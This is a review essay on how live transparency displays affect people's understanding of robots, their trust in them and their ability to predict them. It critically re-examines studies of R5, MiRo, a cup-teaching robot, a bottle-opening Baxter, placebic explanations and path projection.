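Several errors in the paper make these results harder to use. The description of the method assigns the app to Group 1, but the table captions, written answers and discussion all indicate Group 2. The table above treats Group 2 as the app group, which is almost certainly right. If Group 1 had used the app, the results would mean that the app made R5 seem less alive and less trustworthy.

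For "alive", the paper reports t = −0.692 with p = 0.01, which cannot both be correct. The printed means and standard deviations give a t of about −2.69, so the p-value is right and the t is probably a misprint. For "lively", the p-value should be about 0.002, so that result is stronger than the paper claims. The safety table's caption gives a different question, whether the robot was performing as it should, and reports p = 0.6078 where the text reports p = 1. It is therefore unclear which question people were answering.

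The conference paper also says that the earlier ABOD3 display gave people "a higher respect for the system's intelligence". The 2017 experiments found no significant difference in rated intelligence, and the two groups' ratings were almost equal with the phone app.

### When the robot looks alive

R5's exposed wires and circuit boards give people little reason to take it for an animal. To test how much appearance matters, Wortham fitted a robot with a simple bee-like cover. He reports in his thesis that people found it more intelligent and more likeable than a very similar machine-like robot, although the two behaved almost identically.

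The bee disguise made people's accounts of the robot more accurate, and Wortham suggests that they may have watched it more closely. The transparency measures added less to accuracy when the robot wore the cover. Wortham attributes this to the cover drawing attention away from those measures, but another possibility is that people who had already worked out more by watching had less to learn from the display. The cover also led people to overestimate the robot's intelligence.

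The developers of ABOD3-AR planned to study Pepper, a humanoid robot, next. They argue that a human-like appearance will always deceive people at an implicit level, even if they know the robot is a machine. *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024) reports a later pilot study in which people interacted with Pepper and evaluated it. The preliminary results suggest that people may attribute more agency to the robot, roughly the capacity to act for itself, when it displays its goals. This need not be a mistake, because a robot with goals in its plan does pursue them in some sense. But it gives reason to doubt that showing people the program always makes a robot seem more like a mere machine.

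This doubt matters for MiRo, a robot with an animal-like body and animal-like software. *A window into the robot ‘mind’* (Buxton, Kerdegari and colleagues, 2019) describes a live display of its controller, a highly simplified model of how the mammalian brain controls behaviour. The paper starts from a dispute about social robots. The roboticists Breazeal and Scassellati argued in 1999 that people must believe a robot has beliefs, desires and intentions for it to interact with them socially. Wortham and Theodorou replied in 2017 that present-day social robots may work only because people hold this belief, which is false. A lifelike body encourages the belief before the robot has done anything, and Buxton and colleagues want to know whether such a robot can still be useful when people can see how it works.

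Their display is a large diagram of boxes and arrows with live plots inside the boxes. It has four main parts:

- Action selection shows how strongly the current situation calls for each possible action, and which action the controller releases. The controller uses a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that hold actions back until one is selected.
- Spatial attention shows the view from MiRo's cameras and, on request, a map of the objects that attract its attention, such as a toy ball. On the physical robot it can also show where MiRo is attending to sounds.
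- The circadian clock drives a regular sleep cycle and affects the robot's mood.
- Affect shows emotion, mood and sleepiness on a two-dimensional chart. If someone strokes MiRo, they can watch the values change as its tail wags.

Unlike R5's diagram, the action panel gives some indication of why an action did not run, because a viewer can see whether it had little support or only just lost to another. Users can also click on many of the plots for more detail or an explanation. But the diagram leaves out any processing above what its makers call the "brainstem" level of the controller.

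Buxton and colleagues hope the display will refute the belief that MiRo is truly conscious, but the labels could have the opposite effect. "Emotion" here names a value that the program calculates from the robot's senses and internal state, but a viewer who sees a live chart of the robot's moods may well conclude that it has feelings. The diagram is also far more complicated than the six boxes that confused many of R5's viewers.

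The makers also suggest that watching a model of a mammalian brain produce animal-like behaviour might lead people to see their own thoughts and actions in more mechanical terms. They planned experiments on this and on whether the display improves people's understanding of the robot. The 2019 paper contains no tests on people, and it is unclear whether the makers ever published any.

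## A robot that people teach: live display against prior explanation

The R5 experiments did not test whether a short explanation beforehand would have taught viewers as much as the live display. Researchers at Bielefeld University and the Honda Research Institute Europe studied that question with robots that people teach. Visitors' misunderstandings do not affect how R5 roams its pen, but a teacher who misunderstands a learning robot can cause it to fail by giving it lessons it cannot use. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) cites evidence that a robot's success in learning from demonstrations depends considerably on the accuracy of the teacher's mental model.

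### Teaching a robot the word "cup"

In *Why robots should be technical*, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) used a robot with cameras, a microphone and speakers. To teach it the name of an object, a person greets it and says "Learn an object!". The robot agrees and waits for something to appear in front of its lower camera. The person holds up a cup and says "This is a cup", and the robot stores the name.

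Three parts of the software make this work, and the researchers drew each of them on a screen.

- **Object recognition.** The robot cannot recognise cups. It detects printed markers, similar to QR codes, that the researchers stuck to the objects, and it learns by storing a marker's number together with a word. If someone moved the cup's marker to a banana, the robot would call the banana a cup. The screen showed the camera picture with a box around each marker, green if the lesson currently concerned that marker and red if not. Any name the robot had learned appeared above the box.
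- **Speech recognition.** A Google service turned speech into text, and a parser then compared the text with a fixed grammar, which is a set of permitted sentence forms. The robot could do nothing with a sentence outside the grammar, however clearly the person spoke. The screen showed a chat window modelled on WhatsApp. Three dots meant that the robot was ready for speech. The recognised words then appeared in a green bubble if the parser could interpret them and in a red one if it could not.
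- **State machine.** This is a set of steps with rules for moving from one to the next. The robot had to scan a marker before it could accept a name. The researchers expected most lay people to find state machines incomprehensible, so they showed only the current step, as one of five icons for speaking, listening, scanning, storing and working.

The icons leave out the most information. The "Scanning" icon shows the current step but not the steps that may follow, which a teacher needs to know to avoid a mistake.

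The researchers randomly assigned 122 people in the United States to four groups. A baseline group of 24 saw only videos of the robot. Another 38 first watched an instruction video about the three parts, 29 saw the live display alongside the videos of the robot, and 31 saw both. The instruction video covered each part's uses and limits and avoided comparisons with people. For example, it described the microphone as processing speech input, because "hearing" might suggest that the robot could understand whatever a person could.

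Each participant watched one successful lesson and then three failed ones in random order. In each failed lesson, the human teacher made a single mistake, and the robot announced only that something had gone wrong. Participants explained what had happened and why, and the researchers marked each explanation right or wrong. Diagnosing an error is a stricter test than describing a robot in general, because the participant has to work out which of several parts stopped the lesson.

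The table compares each group's explanations with those of the baseline group.

| Teacher's mistake | Instruction video only | Live display only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned the marker away from the camera | Better (p = 0.016) | No clear difference (p = 0.21) | Better (p = 0.002) |
| Said "It is a cup" | No clear difference (p = 0.89) | No clear difference (p = 0.66) | Better (p = 0.035) |
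| Gave the name before showing the cup | No clear difference (p = 0.59) | No clear difference (p = 0.25) | Better (p = 0.018) |
| All three together | No clear difference (p = 0.22) | No clear difference (p = 0.75) | Better (p = 0.0002) |

The live display alone did not help. Across the three failures combined, people who had both the display and the instruction video did better than every other group, including those who had only the video (p = 0.004).

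Hindemith and colleagues conclude that the display on its own made people worse at explaining errors. The display group did somewhat worse than the baseline on the wording and the order of steps, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. They also conclude that the instruction video alone did not help, but this overlooks its apparent benefit for the marker failure. That benefit is only one result among many comparisons, but it is plausible, because viewers who know that the robot responds only to markers can see that the marker is facing the wrong way.

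Participants explained the marker failure far more often than the other two. The researchers attribute this to people's familiarity with QR codes and to the visibility of the mistake. They tested only one failure for each part of the software, so they cannot separate these two reasons or rule out that this video was easier.

### One wrong sentence, seen by four viewers

The wording failure shows how the groups' information differed. The teacher holds up the cup correctly but says "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup". The robot says "Sorry, but something went wrong!" and ends the lesson. The information each group had follows from the study's design, but the mistaken guesses are invented.

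| Group | Evidence about the failure | A reasonable wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The scene, the apology and a memory of the successful lesson | The robot did not recognise the cup |
| Instruction video | Also knows that the robot accepts only certain sentences, and detects only markers | The camera missed the marker |
| Live display | Also sees "It is a cup" in a red bubble | Red means that the robot disagrees that it is a cup |
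| Both | Knows about the permitted sentences and sees the red bubble | Few remain, since the words are correct and only their form can be at fault |

The instruction video lists possible causes but gives viewers no way to choose between them. The display shows that something is wrong with the sentence, but every word in the bubble is right, so viewers may well decide that the robot heard perfectly and look for the fault elsewhere. To read the bubble correctly, they have to know that this robot recognises words and interprets sentences in separate steps, a distinction people seldom have to make when they talk to each other.

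Hindemith and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They suggest that people with only the instruction video could not apply what they knew because they couldn't see the robot's current state, while the display alone left too much room for interpretation. They also blame information overload. The display videos did divide the screen between two camera pictures, the chat window, the icon and the lesson, but the group with both the instruction video and the display had the same crowded screen and did best, so crowding can't be the whole explanation.

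It is less certain that viewers needed the concepts, because a key to the colours may have been enough. A line under the chat window reading "Red: words recognised, sentence not permitted" would have given the display group the missing fact when they needed it. The researchers did not test a labelled display like this, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanation has to come before the display or could be part of it.

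People who had seen the instruction video were much more likely to list the microphone among the robot's components, but they were no better at explaining the wording failure. *What you need to know about a learning robot* (2023) starts from the question of which facts matter and describes a method for studying it. Researchers ask lay people how a robot learns, before and after they train one, and check whether the answers contain the concepts that experts use.

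The right display may also depend on whether people need to notice an error or explain it. In *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, the designers chose icons with text because a changing camera picture would have made it harder to track what the robot had recorded. They add that a camera view could be relevant when someone wants to know why the robot missed an object.

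### A control program built to be understood

According to a later paper by the group, only about a third of participants in the cup study could explain the failure caused by the order of steps. The researchers responded by changing the robot's control program as well as its display. Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021), in *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency*, describe FAMILIAR, a program that they deliberately kept simple so that lay people could follow it. It has three kinds of element:

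- A semantic sensor reduces raw data to a simple fact, such as whether a person is in sight.
- A behaviour is an action with its preconditions, which are the sensor values it requires, and its predecessors, which are the behaviours that have to finish before it.
- An interaction protocol is a group of behaviours that serve one goal. Each protocol has a priority.

Whenever the sensor readings change, the program works out which behaviours are now possible. It prefers the protocol already under way, unless one with a higher priority is ready. Within a protocol, it favours behaviours that follow on from the last one completed. Only one behaviour runs at a time, so that users have just one to track.

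The researchers tested FAMILIAR online with 81 people and a simulated robot in an unfurnished flat. Each participant had 30 minutes to teach the robot three areas, such as the kitchen. They clicked to move a human figure and typed commands into a chat window. One command made the robot follow the figure. When the robot was in the right place, another command made it store its position under the area's name.

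A diagram below the flat showed the sensors as icons and the behaviours as boxes, with arrows to their predecessors. The live version also showed each sensor's current value and made the running behaviour green and larger. In an active protocol, preconditions were green if they held and red if they did not. Users could therefore see which condition was blocking a behaviour, which R5's dimming boxes could not show.

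The diagram left out how the robot arrived at its sensor values. The researchers argue that lay people could do nothing about errors at that level, but the simplification can mislead them. In the simulation, "in sight" meant only that the figure was within a certain distance, so the robot could "see" someone through a wall, and the sensor icon would not show this.

### Watching the steps or setting them

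Half the participants had the live version of the diagram, and the others had a static one. The researchers also tested an alternative to watching by having half of each group set the robot's sequence of steps themselves before teaching it. These participants used a form-like editor, choosing sensors and required values from menus and entering the number of the preceding behaviour. A tutorial led them all to the same finished protocol, so they were copying a plan more than designing one. The other half of each group watched a video of how to complete the task.

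Afterwards everyone took a multiple-choice test on the program. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent.

| Group | Taught all three areas | Score on questions about behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Static diagram | 13 of 20 | 35% |
| Live diagram | 17 of 21 | 45% |
| Static diagram, set the steps | 12 of 20 | 70% |
| Live diagram, set the steps | 12 of 20 | 58% |

The live diagram did not measurably improve people's knowledge, even of the program's processes, which it was supposed to explain. More people completed the task with the live diagram than with the static one (81 per cent against 65). Hindemith and colleagues suggest that the knowledge test may have missed something people learned from the live display. That could explain the difference in completion rates, but chance could easily account for it too (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.31).

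This study compares a richer live display with a plainer one, among people who had already had an explanation. Every participant first watched a film of more than eight minutes about the program and its diagram. All four groups also had the chat window, which coloured each command green or red, showed how the robot had interpreted it and announced when parts of the program started or stopped. Colours on the floor marked the areas that the robot had learned. The nearest comparison in the cup study is between the group with both aids and the group with only the instruction video. The display clearly helped there. In the flat, the difference was in the same direction but too small to rely on.

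In his doctoral thesis, *Development of Transparency Mechanisms to shape Functional Mental Models* (2022), Hindemith concludes that an instruction video combined with a display improves mental models most. The evidence comes from the cup study, because everyone in the flat study saw the explanatory film. The film does not seem to have taught much, since people with the static diagram scored 39 per cent on the whole test, barely above guessing.

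People who set the steps by hand scored higher on the whole test (p = 0.006), mostly because they did better on the questions about behaviours. They had just been filling in the parts of a behaviour, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the vocabulary.

However, the exercise did not make them better teachers, and it kept many of them from teaching at all. Of the 40 people who set the steps, 16 failed the task, and 14 of those never taught the robot a single area. The researchers attribute this to the editor, which some people spent too long on and others could not complete. Of the 26 who taught at least one area, 24 taught all three, compared with 30 of 37 people who had not used the editor. This comparison leaves out the people who found the editor hardest, so it does not show that hands-on practice helped. People who used the editor also rated the whole system as less usable.

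### Errors, knowledge and human-likeness

Many people in the flat made mistakes because they treated the robot as a chatbot that would reply to anything. A button next to the text box opened a list of commands, but many never used it. Others got the robot to follow them to the right place but didn't give the second command. The researchers had chosen a chat window because it was familiar, but they suspect it encouraged the confusion, since people use such windows to talk to other people and to chatbots.

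There is slight evidence that the live diagram prevented another kind of error. Among people who completed the task, those with the diagram moved the figure out of the robot's range 6.7 times on average, compared with 9.2 times for those without it (p = 0.068). People who gave fewer wrong commands knew more about the program's processes, but the paper does not compare wrong commands by which display people had.

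Hindemith and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the program improves the interaction and even makes success possible. People who taught all three areas scored higher on the knowledge test (p = 0.027), but they took it after the task, so they may have learned how the robot works from half an hour of teaching it successfully. The editor provides better evidence because the researchers assigned people to it at random, and it raised knowledge without raising success. That result is also inconclusive because so many people ran out of time.

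In both studies, people who performed better saw the robot as less human-like. In the cup study, those who explained all three failures rated it less human-like than those who explained none. In the flat study, people who rated it less human-like were more likely to complete the task, though the paper reports this result as p = 0.0518 in the text and p = 0.0158 in a table. The researchers believe that treating the robot as a person leads people to give it the wrong commands, but concede that failing could also lead people to see it as more human-like. People in the flat study who saw the robot as more human-like also rated the system as more usable, so a designer who relied on the usability ratings would give the most weight to people who did worse.

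Neither paper reports how well people felt they understood the robot or how much they trusted it, so the evidence for openness about limits comes only from performance. *Should robots display what they hear?* discusses research on a medical robot that announced its current and upcoming actions, which made people more comfortable and trusting. But a later paper on the same robot suggested that revealing its real capabilities and processing may hinder interaction.

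### Why the R5 display worked without a lesson

The R5 display helped viewers without any prior explanation, whereas the display alone did not help viewers of the cup lessons. These results are compatible because the two tasks required different things of a display. R5's viewers could take much of their answer from labels such as "Detect Human". The cup viewers had to say why a lesson had failed, but no label on their screen read "sentence not permitted" or "name given too early", so they had to infer the rule from a colour or an icon.

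R5's viewers also struggled when the screen did require them to infer something, as with the Sleep drive. The developers who used the live trace to find out why R5 hit obstacles knew the concepts and could see the display, like the most successful group in the cup study.

In a fairer comparison, R5's viewers would try to explain a fault of that kind, with and without a short lesson on how the robot's drives take control from each other. Judging by the Bielefeld evidence, the diagram alone would probably not be enough for them to explain it.

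## A robot opening medicine bottles: trust and prediction

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) measured trust and prediction in the same viewers, whereas the Bielefeld studies did not measure trust. In the study, a two-armed robot called Baxter learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps. The task is hard to follow by eye because a gripper that presses down on a cap before twisting it looks much like one that only twists.

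### Learning from a glove

People wearing a glove with 26 force sensors opened bottles 64 times. One bottle had an ordinary cap, another opened with a push and a twist, and the third opened with a pinch and a twist. The researchers used these recordings to train two models, each able to choose the robot's next action.

- **A grammar of actions.** The researchers labelled each action with a word such as "grasp", "push" or "twist", so that each demonstration became a sentence. A program then worked out rules that could produce these sentences, for example that either a push or a pinch may follow a grasp, and how likely each choice is. From the actions so far, the grammar gives the probability of every possible next action. It uses no sensor readings.
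- **A model of hand forces.** A gripper cannot simply copy a five-fingered hand, so this model uses neural networks to translate between the two. One network compresses 80 measurements of the hand's pose and forces into eight numbers. Another converts the gripper's position and forces into the same eight numbers, and a third predicts what a human demonstrator would do next in that state. The model considers only the current forces and action, so it cannot plan several steps ahead.

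A program called a parser combines the two models by searching for the most jointly probable sequence of actions that the grammar allows. In a small example from the paper's supplement, the grammar alone gives the action after a grasp a 0.6 probability of being a push and 0.4 of being a pinch. Once the parser adds predictions from the sensors, "grasp, pinch" scores 0.119 and "grasp, push" scores 0.060, so the parser selects the pinch.

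The robot made 31 attempts at each of five bottles, two of them new to it. It succeeded significantly more often with the grammar and force model combined than with either alone. The two models did about equally well overall (p = 0.72), though the force model did better on the pinch cap and the grammar did better on the new bottles.

### Five groups of viewers

Edmonds and colleagues randomly assigned students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to five groups and analysed the answers of 150, 30 in each group. Everyone watched the same two videos, in which the robot opened a bottle once and failed to open it once. One group saw only the videos. The others also saw one of these:

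- the live action steps, a diagram of the robot's plan that changed with each action
- the live force picture, a drawing of the gripper whose palm turned from green to red as the force increased
- both live panels
- a text summary at the end of the video, for example that the key actions were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times.

The live panels came from the robot's own models, but the researchers wrote the text summaries themselves.

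Viewers then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. Finally, everyone watched the robot make a new attempt at the same bottle, without any panel or summary. After each action, viewers chose the robot's next action from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The supplement to the paper by Edmonds and colleagues gives the averages.

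| Group | Trust, out of 100 | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Live action steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Live force picture | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both live panels | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

People who had seen the live action steps, with or without the force picture, trusted the robot more and predicted its behavior better than the group without an explanation. The gain in prediction is the more valuable result, because these viewers no longer had the screen and had to remember what they had learned, whereas R5's viewers could still copy the label "Detect Human" from the screen. It is also statistically stronger. Of all the differences in trust and prediction, only the two gains in prediction (p = 0.004 for the action steps and 0.002 for both panels) remain significant after a strict correction for the ten possible comparisons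 among five groups.

The text group had the lowest trust, yet predicted the robot's actions better than people who had no explanation (p = 0.036, before any correction). Edmonds and colleagues conclude that a text summary is not an effective way to gain trust, and their trust ratings support this. But the text group's prediction score was only about five points below that of the group that saw the live action steps, and this difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.41, calculated from the printed averages and standard deviations). A designer who wanted people to predict the robot's next action might therefore reasonably choose the summary. The experiment gives good evidence that the action steps taught people something, but little evidence that people had to see them live.

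The researchers treat prediction accuracy as another measure of trust, reasoning that people trust a machine more when they can predict it. The text group fits this view poorly. The view also fails for a bad robot, because someone who correctly predicts its every failure understands it well and has good reason not to trust it. Prediction accuracy is better described as a measure of objective understanding.

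The prediction test was narrow. Viewers saw another attempt at the bottle they already knew, so they could do well by remembering the order of the steps. The new attempt also succeeded, so viewers never had to predict a failure.

### The part that works and the part that persuades

Edmonds and colleagues conclude more broadly that the component that helps a robot most with its task is not necessarily the one that raises trust most. The force model was important for the most difficult cap, but the force picture alone did not significantly raise trust, and adding it to the action steps raised average trust by less than a point.

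This is plausible because the robot needs to sense whether it has pressed hard enough to release the lock, while a viewer mostly needs to know the order of the steps. A red palm does not show whether the gripper is pushing or pinching. The researchers suggest that the action steps probably make the robot seem to be deciding rationally, while force readings may be too tedious to give that impression.

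The evidence for the contrast is modest, though. Only the action steps raised trust significantly compared with no explanation, but the difference in trust between the action steps and the force picture was not significant (p is about 0.16, again from the printed figures). The researchers also excluded 13 of 163 recruits who failed a check of whether they understood the force picture, so the picture might do worse with people who haven't been screened this way.

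If the conclusion is right, choosing a display by its trust scores is risky. A designer who did so would keep the action steps and drop the force picture. If the robot then failed because it pressed too lightly, the diagram would accurately show a push followed by a twist but omit the force reading that explains the failure. Even the force picture shows only what goes into the neural networks, not how they use it to choose an action.

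### Trust without information

The main objection to judging a display by trust is that it can raise trust without telling people anything. The researchers suggest that the action steps may give an impression of rationality, which is compatible with this objection. As with the phone display for R5, no group saw a meaningless moving diagram for comparison. The better predictions show that the action steps carried information, but not that this information raised trust.

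Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the objection with a diet app. A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but no content. The idea comes from an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 per cent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 per cent if she said only that she had to make copies.

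Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people with a background in IT to use an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw fuller explanations that mentioned calories and nutritional values and stated how certain the system was.

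| Answer or choice | No explanation | Placebic | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in trust between no explanation and an empty one would be unlikely to arise by chance, even in such small groups (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.005). The salad result is weaker (p = 0.09), but it matters because those four people acted on the recommendation. People's sense that they understood rose just as sharply, so it is no safer a measure than trust.

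The app also had no algorithm. It was a mock-up with prepared recommendations, so even the fuller explanations described calculations that never took place. Trust was higher with both kinds of explanation, although neither was faithful.

However, the placebic explanations had some content. One told people that they would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. This is a promise without a reason, and all four people in that group who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. Some of the effect may therefore come from ordinary persuasion.

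Empty or false explanations do not always increase trust either. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with the help of an AI's prediction, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the prediction when it came with a plausible but bogus explanation than when it came with none. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that neither sensible nor random explanations made people trust a very inaccurate text classifier. People could apparently see its mistakes for themselves. With the diet app, nobody could check whether the mother lost weight. Someone who watches a robot for five minutes often has no chance to see its mistakes either.

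### When openness lowers opinion

Trust can also fall when people learn something true about a system. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied a writing tool called the E-meter, which estimates how positive or negative a text is while someone types it. Its live display shows almost the entire calculation, although the tool is not a robot. The program learned weights for 600 words from 6,249 diary-like entries whose writers had rated their own mood. Each time the user finishes a word, the program recalculates the total and moves a gauge between red and green.

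In the more transparent version, positive words also turn green and negative ones orange or red, so a user can see which words moved the gauge. The colours also reveal that the tool ignores context, which is its main weakness. One participant wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw the tool count "thrilled" as very positive.

In their main experiment, 41 people recruited online each wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience. Some saw only the gauge, and others also saw the coloured words. Participants then rated their own text and the tool's verdict on the same seven-point scale from negative to positive. The gap between these ratings shows how far the tool departed from what the writer expected. They also rated the tool's accuracy from 1 to 7. The printed regression gives these predictions:

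| Gap between the writer's view and the tool's verdict | Rated accuracy, gauge only | Rated accuracy, gauge and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

When the verdict matched their own view, people who saw the coloured words thought less of the tool than people who saw only the gauge did. When the verdict was far from their own view, they thought more of it, apparently because they could see that the tool was handling most of the words sensibly. *What Are You Hiding?* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), a shorter report of the experiment, describes this as transparency compressing people's ratings of accuracy. The study is small, and two of the printed standard errors don't fit their p-values, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

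The paper mostly treats the lower ratings as a drawback and suggests that openness might do more harm than good for a highly accurate system. But the tool in the study was not highly accurate. It explained only a quarter of the variation in people's moods and was wrong by about 16 points out of 100 on average. A near-perfect rating after one lucky match was therefore too generous, and people who marked the tool down for ignoring context had learned of a real limitation.

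Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, had 74 people use both versions. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, they trusted the two equally and split 37 to 37 on which they would rather use. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge did so because they wrongly thought it took the whole text into account. They could believe this because the plain gauge was less transparent, but both versions used the same word list.

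Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with simple feedback and adding detail later, partly because this hides errors that would put users off. This is sensible if the detail only distracts users, as 13 participants complained, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference, but not if it hides errors users need to know about. Hiding errors does little harm in a tool that rates diary entries, but a care robot that confuses two medicine bottles should not hide this to make a better first impression.

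The problem becomes worse when a system's reasons are accurate but strange. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, whatever its actual accuracy. A neural network may well rely on features that look odd to people, so a designer who wants high trust scores has an incentive to show reasons that people find natural, even if the network did not use them.

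### Which measure to prefer

A designer who has to choose between trust and prediction should prefer prediction, because predictions can be checked as right or wrong. Explanations have raised trust ratings in some recent studies and lowered them in others. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), all three kinds of explanation for an optimisation program raised trust. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations lowered trust in a system that deserved to be trusted. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports that trust in an assistive robot that explained its route was closely related to people's satisfaction with the explanations. The diet app suggests that inaccurate explanations can also satisfy people, so higher trust may not mean that the explanations were accurate.

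People's trust ratings may also not match their behaviour. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), people supervised a robot while doing another task. An explanation changed their behaviour at first, but the difference faded over repeated trials. Their survey answers did not reflect the change in trust. A thesis by Papenmeier also found a mismatch between the trust people reported and the trust they showed. These findings support the advice in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) to combine a trust scale with a measure of behaviour, such as how often people rely on the robot.

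Trust still matters because it affects how people use a system. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of AI assistants, found that users with high trust more often accepted wrong advice, and users with low trust more often rejected good advice. Designers can therefore use a trust score as a warning that people may rely on a system too much or too little, but not as a target to maximise.

### What a test of calibrated trust would need

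Testing whether a display gives people calibrated trust requires a robot that sometimes fails, in a pattern people could learn. Participants must also decide each time whether to rely on the robot, with something to gain or lose. In the bottle experiment, the robot failed in one of the two videos, but participants made no such decisions, and the researchers did not compare the trust ratings with the robot's success rate.

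Suppose that, in a hypothetical version of the experiment, the robot opens 90 per cent of push caps but only 30 per cent of pinch caps. Participants see ten bottles of each kind. For each bottle, they can let the robot try or open it themselves. They gain a point if the robot succeeds, lose a point if it fails, and score nothing if they open the bottle themselves.

| Group | Push caps left to the robot | Pinch caps left to the robot | Expected points |
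|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2.4 |
| Display that only reassures | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3.6 |
| Display that reveals the weakness | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6.4 |

The reassuring display would probably get the highest trust rating. It also scores more points than no display, because this robot succeeds more than half the time. The display that reveals the weakness scores much higher still, even though the people who see it rely on the robot least. Finding out why would require a record of each separate decision.

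Recent robot studies contain parts of such a test. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people watch videos of a robot that picked up objects and sometimes failed, then bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. This is a useful measure because a sensible person should bet on the robot only if it succeeds more than half the time. However, the study varied the robot's failures and did not vary a display of its decisions.

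In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), people had to choose between a healthcare robot's account and a family member's memory. The researchers varied how transparent and how sociable the robot was, but its trust and transparency ratings did not differ significantly between versions. People who sided with the family member gave the robot slightly lower trust ratings, but this difference was also not significant.

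*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) comes closer to showing people a robot's limits. In an assembly task with 41 participants, the researchers used computer graphics to mark what the robot could and could not see, and measured participants' accuracy and confidence. Deeper eye sockets, which suggest a narrower field of view, made people more accurate. But these markers show a fixed limit of the robot rather than its decisions as it makes them.

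Experiments with on-screen AI advisers suggest that the information shown affects when people rely on them. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, reports that showing the AI's confidence helped people rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A chart of its past performance made them rely on it more, even when it was wrong. For the bottle robot, this would favour showing a live estimate of its chance of opening the current cap over a tally of bottles opened, provided that the estimate was accurate.

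The test would also have to last longer than one session. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that confidence can grow over many uneventful handovers while the robot's hardware wears out. Someone who had learned on the first day to open the pinch caps herself might stop doing so after a month of push caps, and a one-hour study would miss that change.

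## Showing where a robot will go next

Viewers of the bottle-opening robot had to work out its next action from what they had learned earlier. A display can instead draw the next movement, for example as a line on the floor or an arrow in the air, and viewers can see within seconds whether the robot follows it. Designers use projectors, phones and headsets for this, and some self-driving cars show their planned path on a screen. The phone app ABOD3-AR also put graphics beside a robot, but the graphics listed the robot's drives rather than showing its route.

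### From the planner to the floor

A robot that navigates by map often plans its route in two stages. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a display that shows the plan from each stage. When the robot receives a destination, a global planner calculates a route once, using a map of known fixed obstacles. A local planner then keeps recalculating the next stretch to avoid collisions. Each planner produces a list of waypoints, or positions along the route, and the display draws a cube at each one, green for the global plan and blue for the local plan.

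The waypoints are coordinates on the robot's map, but a headset has a separate map of the room, so software has to align the two. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, did this for a robot dog. The robot and the headset first detected the same printed marker, which gave a rough alignment. A program then refined the alignment throughout the session by fitting the robot's laser scans to the headset's 3D map. With the maps aligned, the headset can draw an arrow that seems to stay in one place on the floor while the wearer walks around.

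A projector mounted on the robot needs only the path relative to the robot, and everyone nearby can see the projected path without a device of their own. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) offers free software for projecting a robot's path onto its surroundings.

### When the drawing is wrong

A drawn path is correct only until the robot replans. If a man steps into a corridor, the global route may run straight through him because the robot planned it before he arrived, while the local route bends around him. Showing only the global route would give observers a steady picture that is now wrong, while showing only the local route would give them a current one that might keep shifting. A display can draw both, but lay observers would then have to know which colour marks which route.

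Constant redrawing can also make a display useless. A team at the University of Colorado Boulder tried drawing virtual walls around a drone's future path to show people where not to walk. Daniel Szafir, who supervised the work, says in an interview reprinted by VRROOM as *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers* that the walls kept appearing and disappearing as the drone moved. They cluttered people's view and confused them, so the team dropped the idea. Qu and colleagues instead drew fixed marks on the floor and hid the part of the path already travelled, which reduced flicker.

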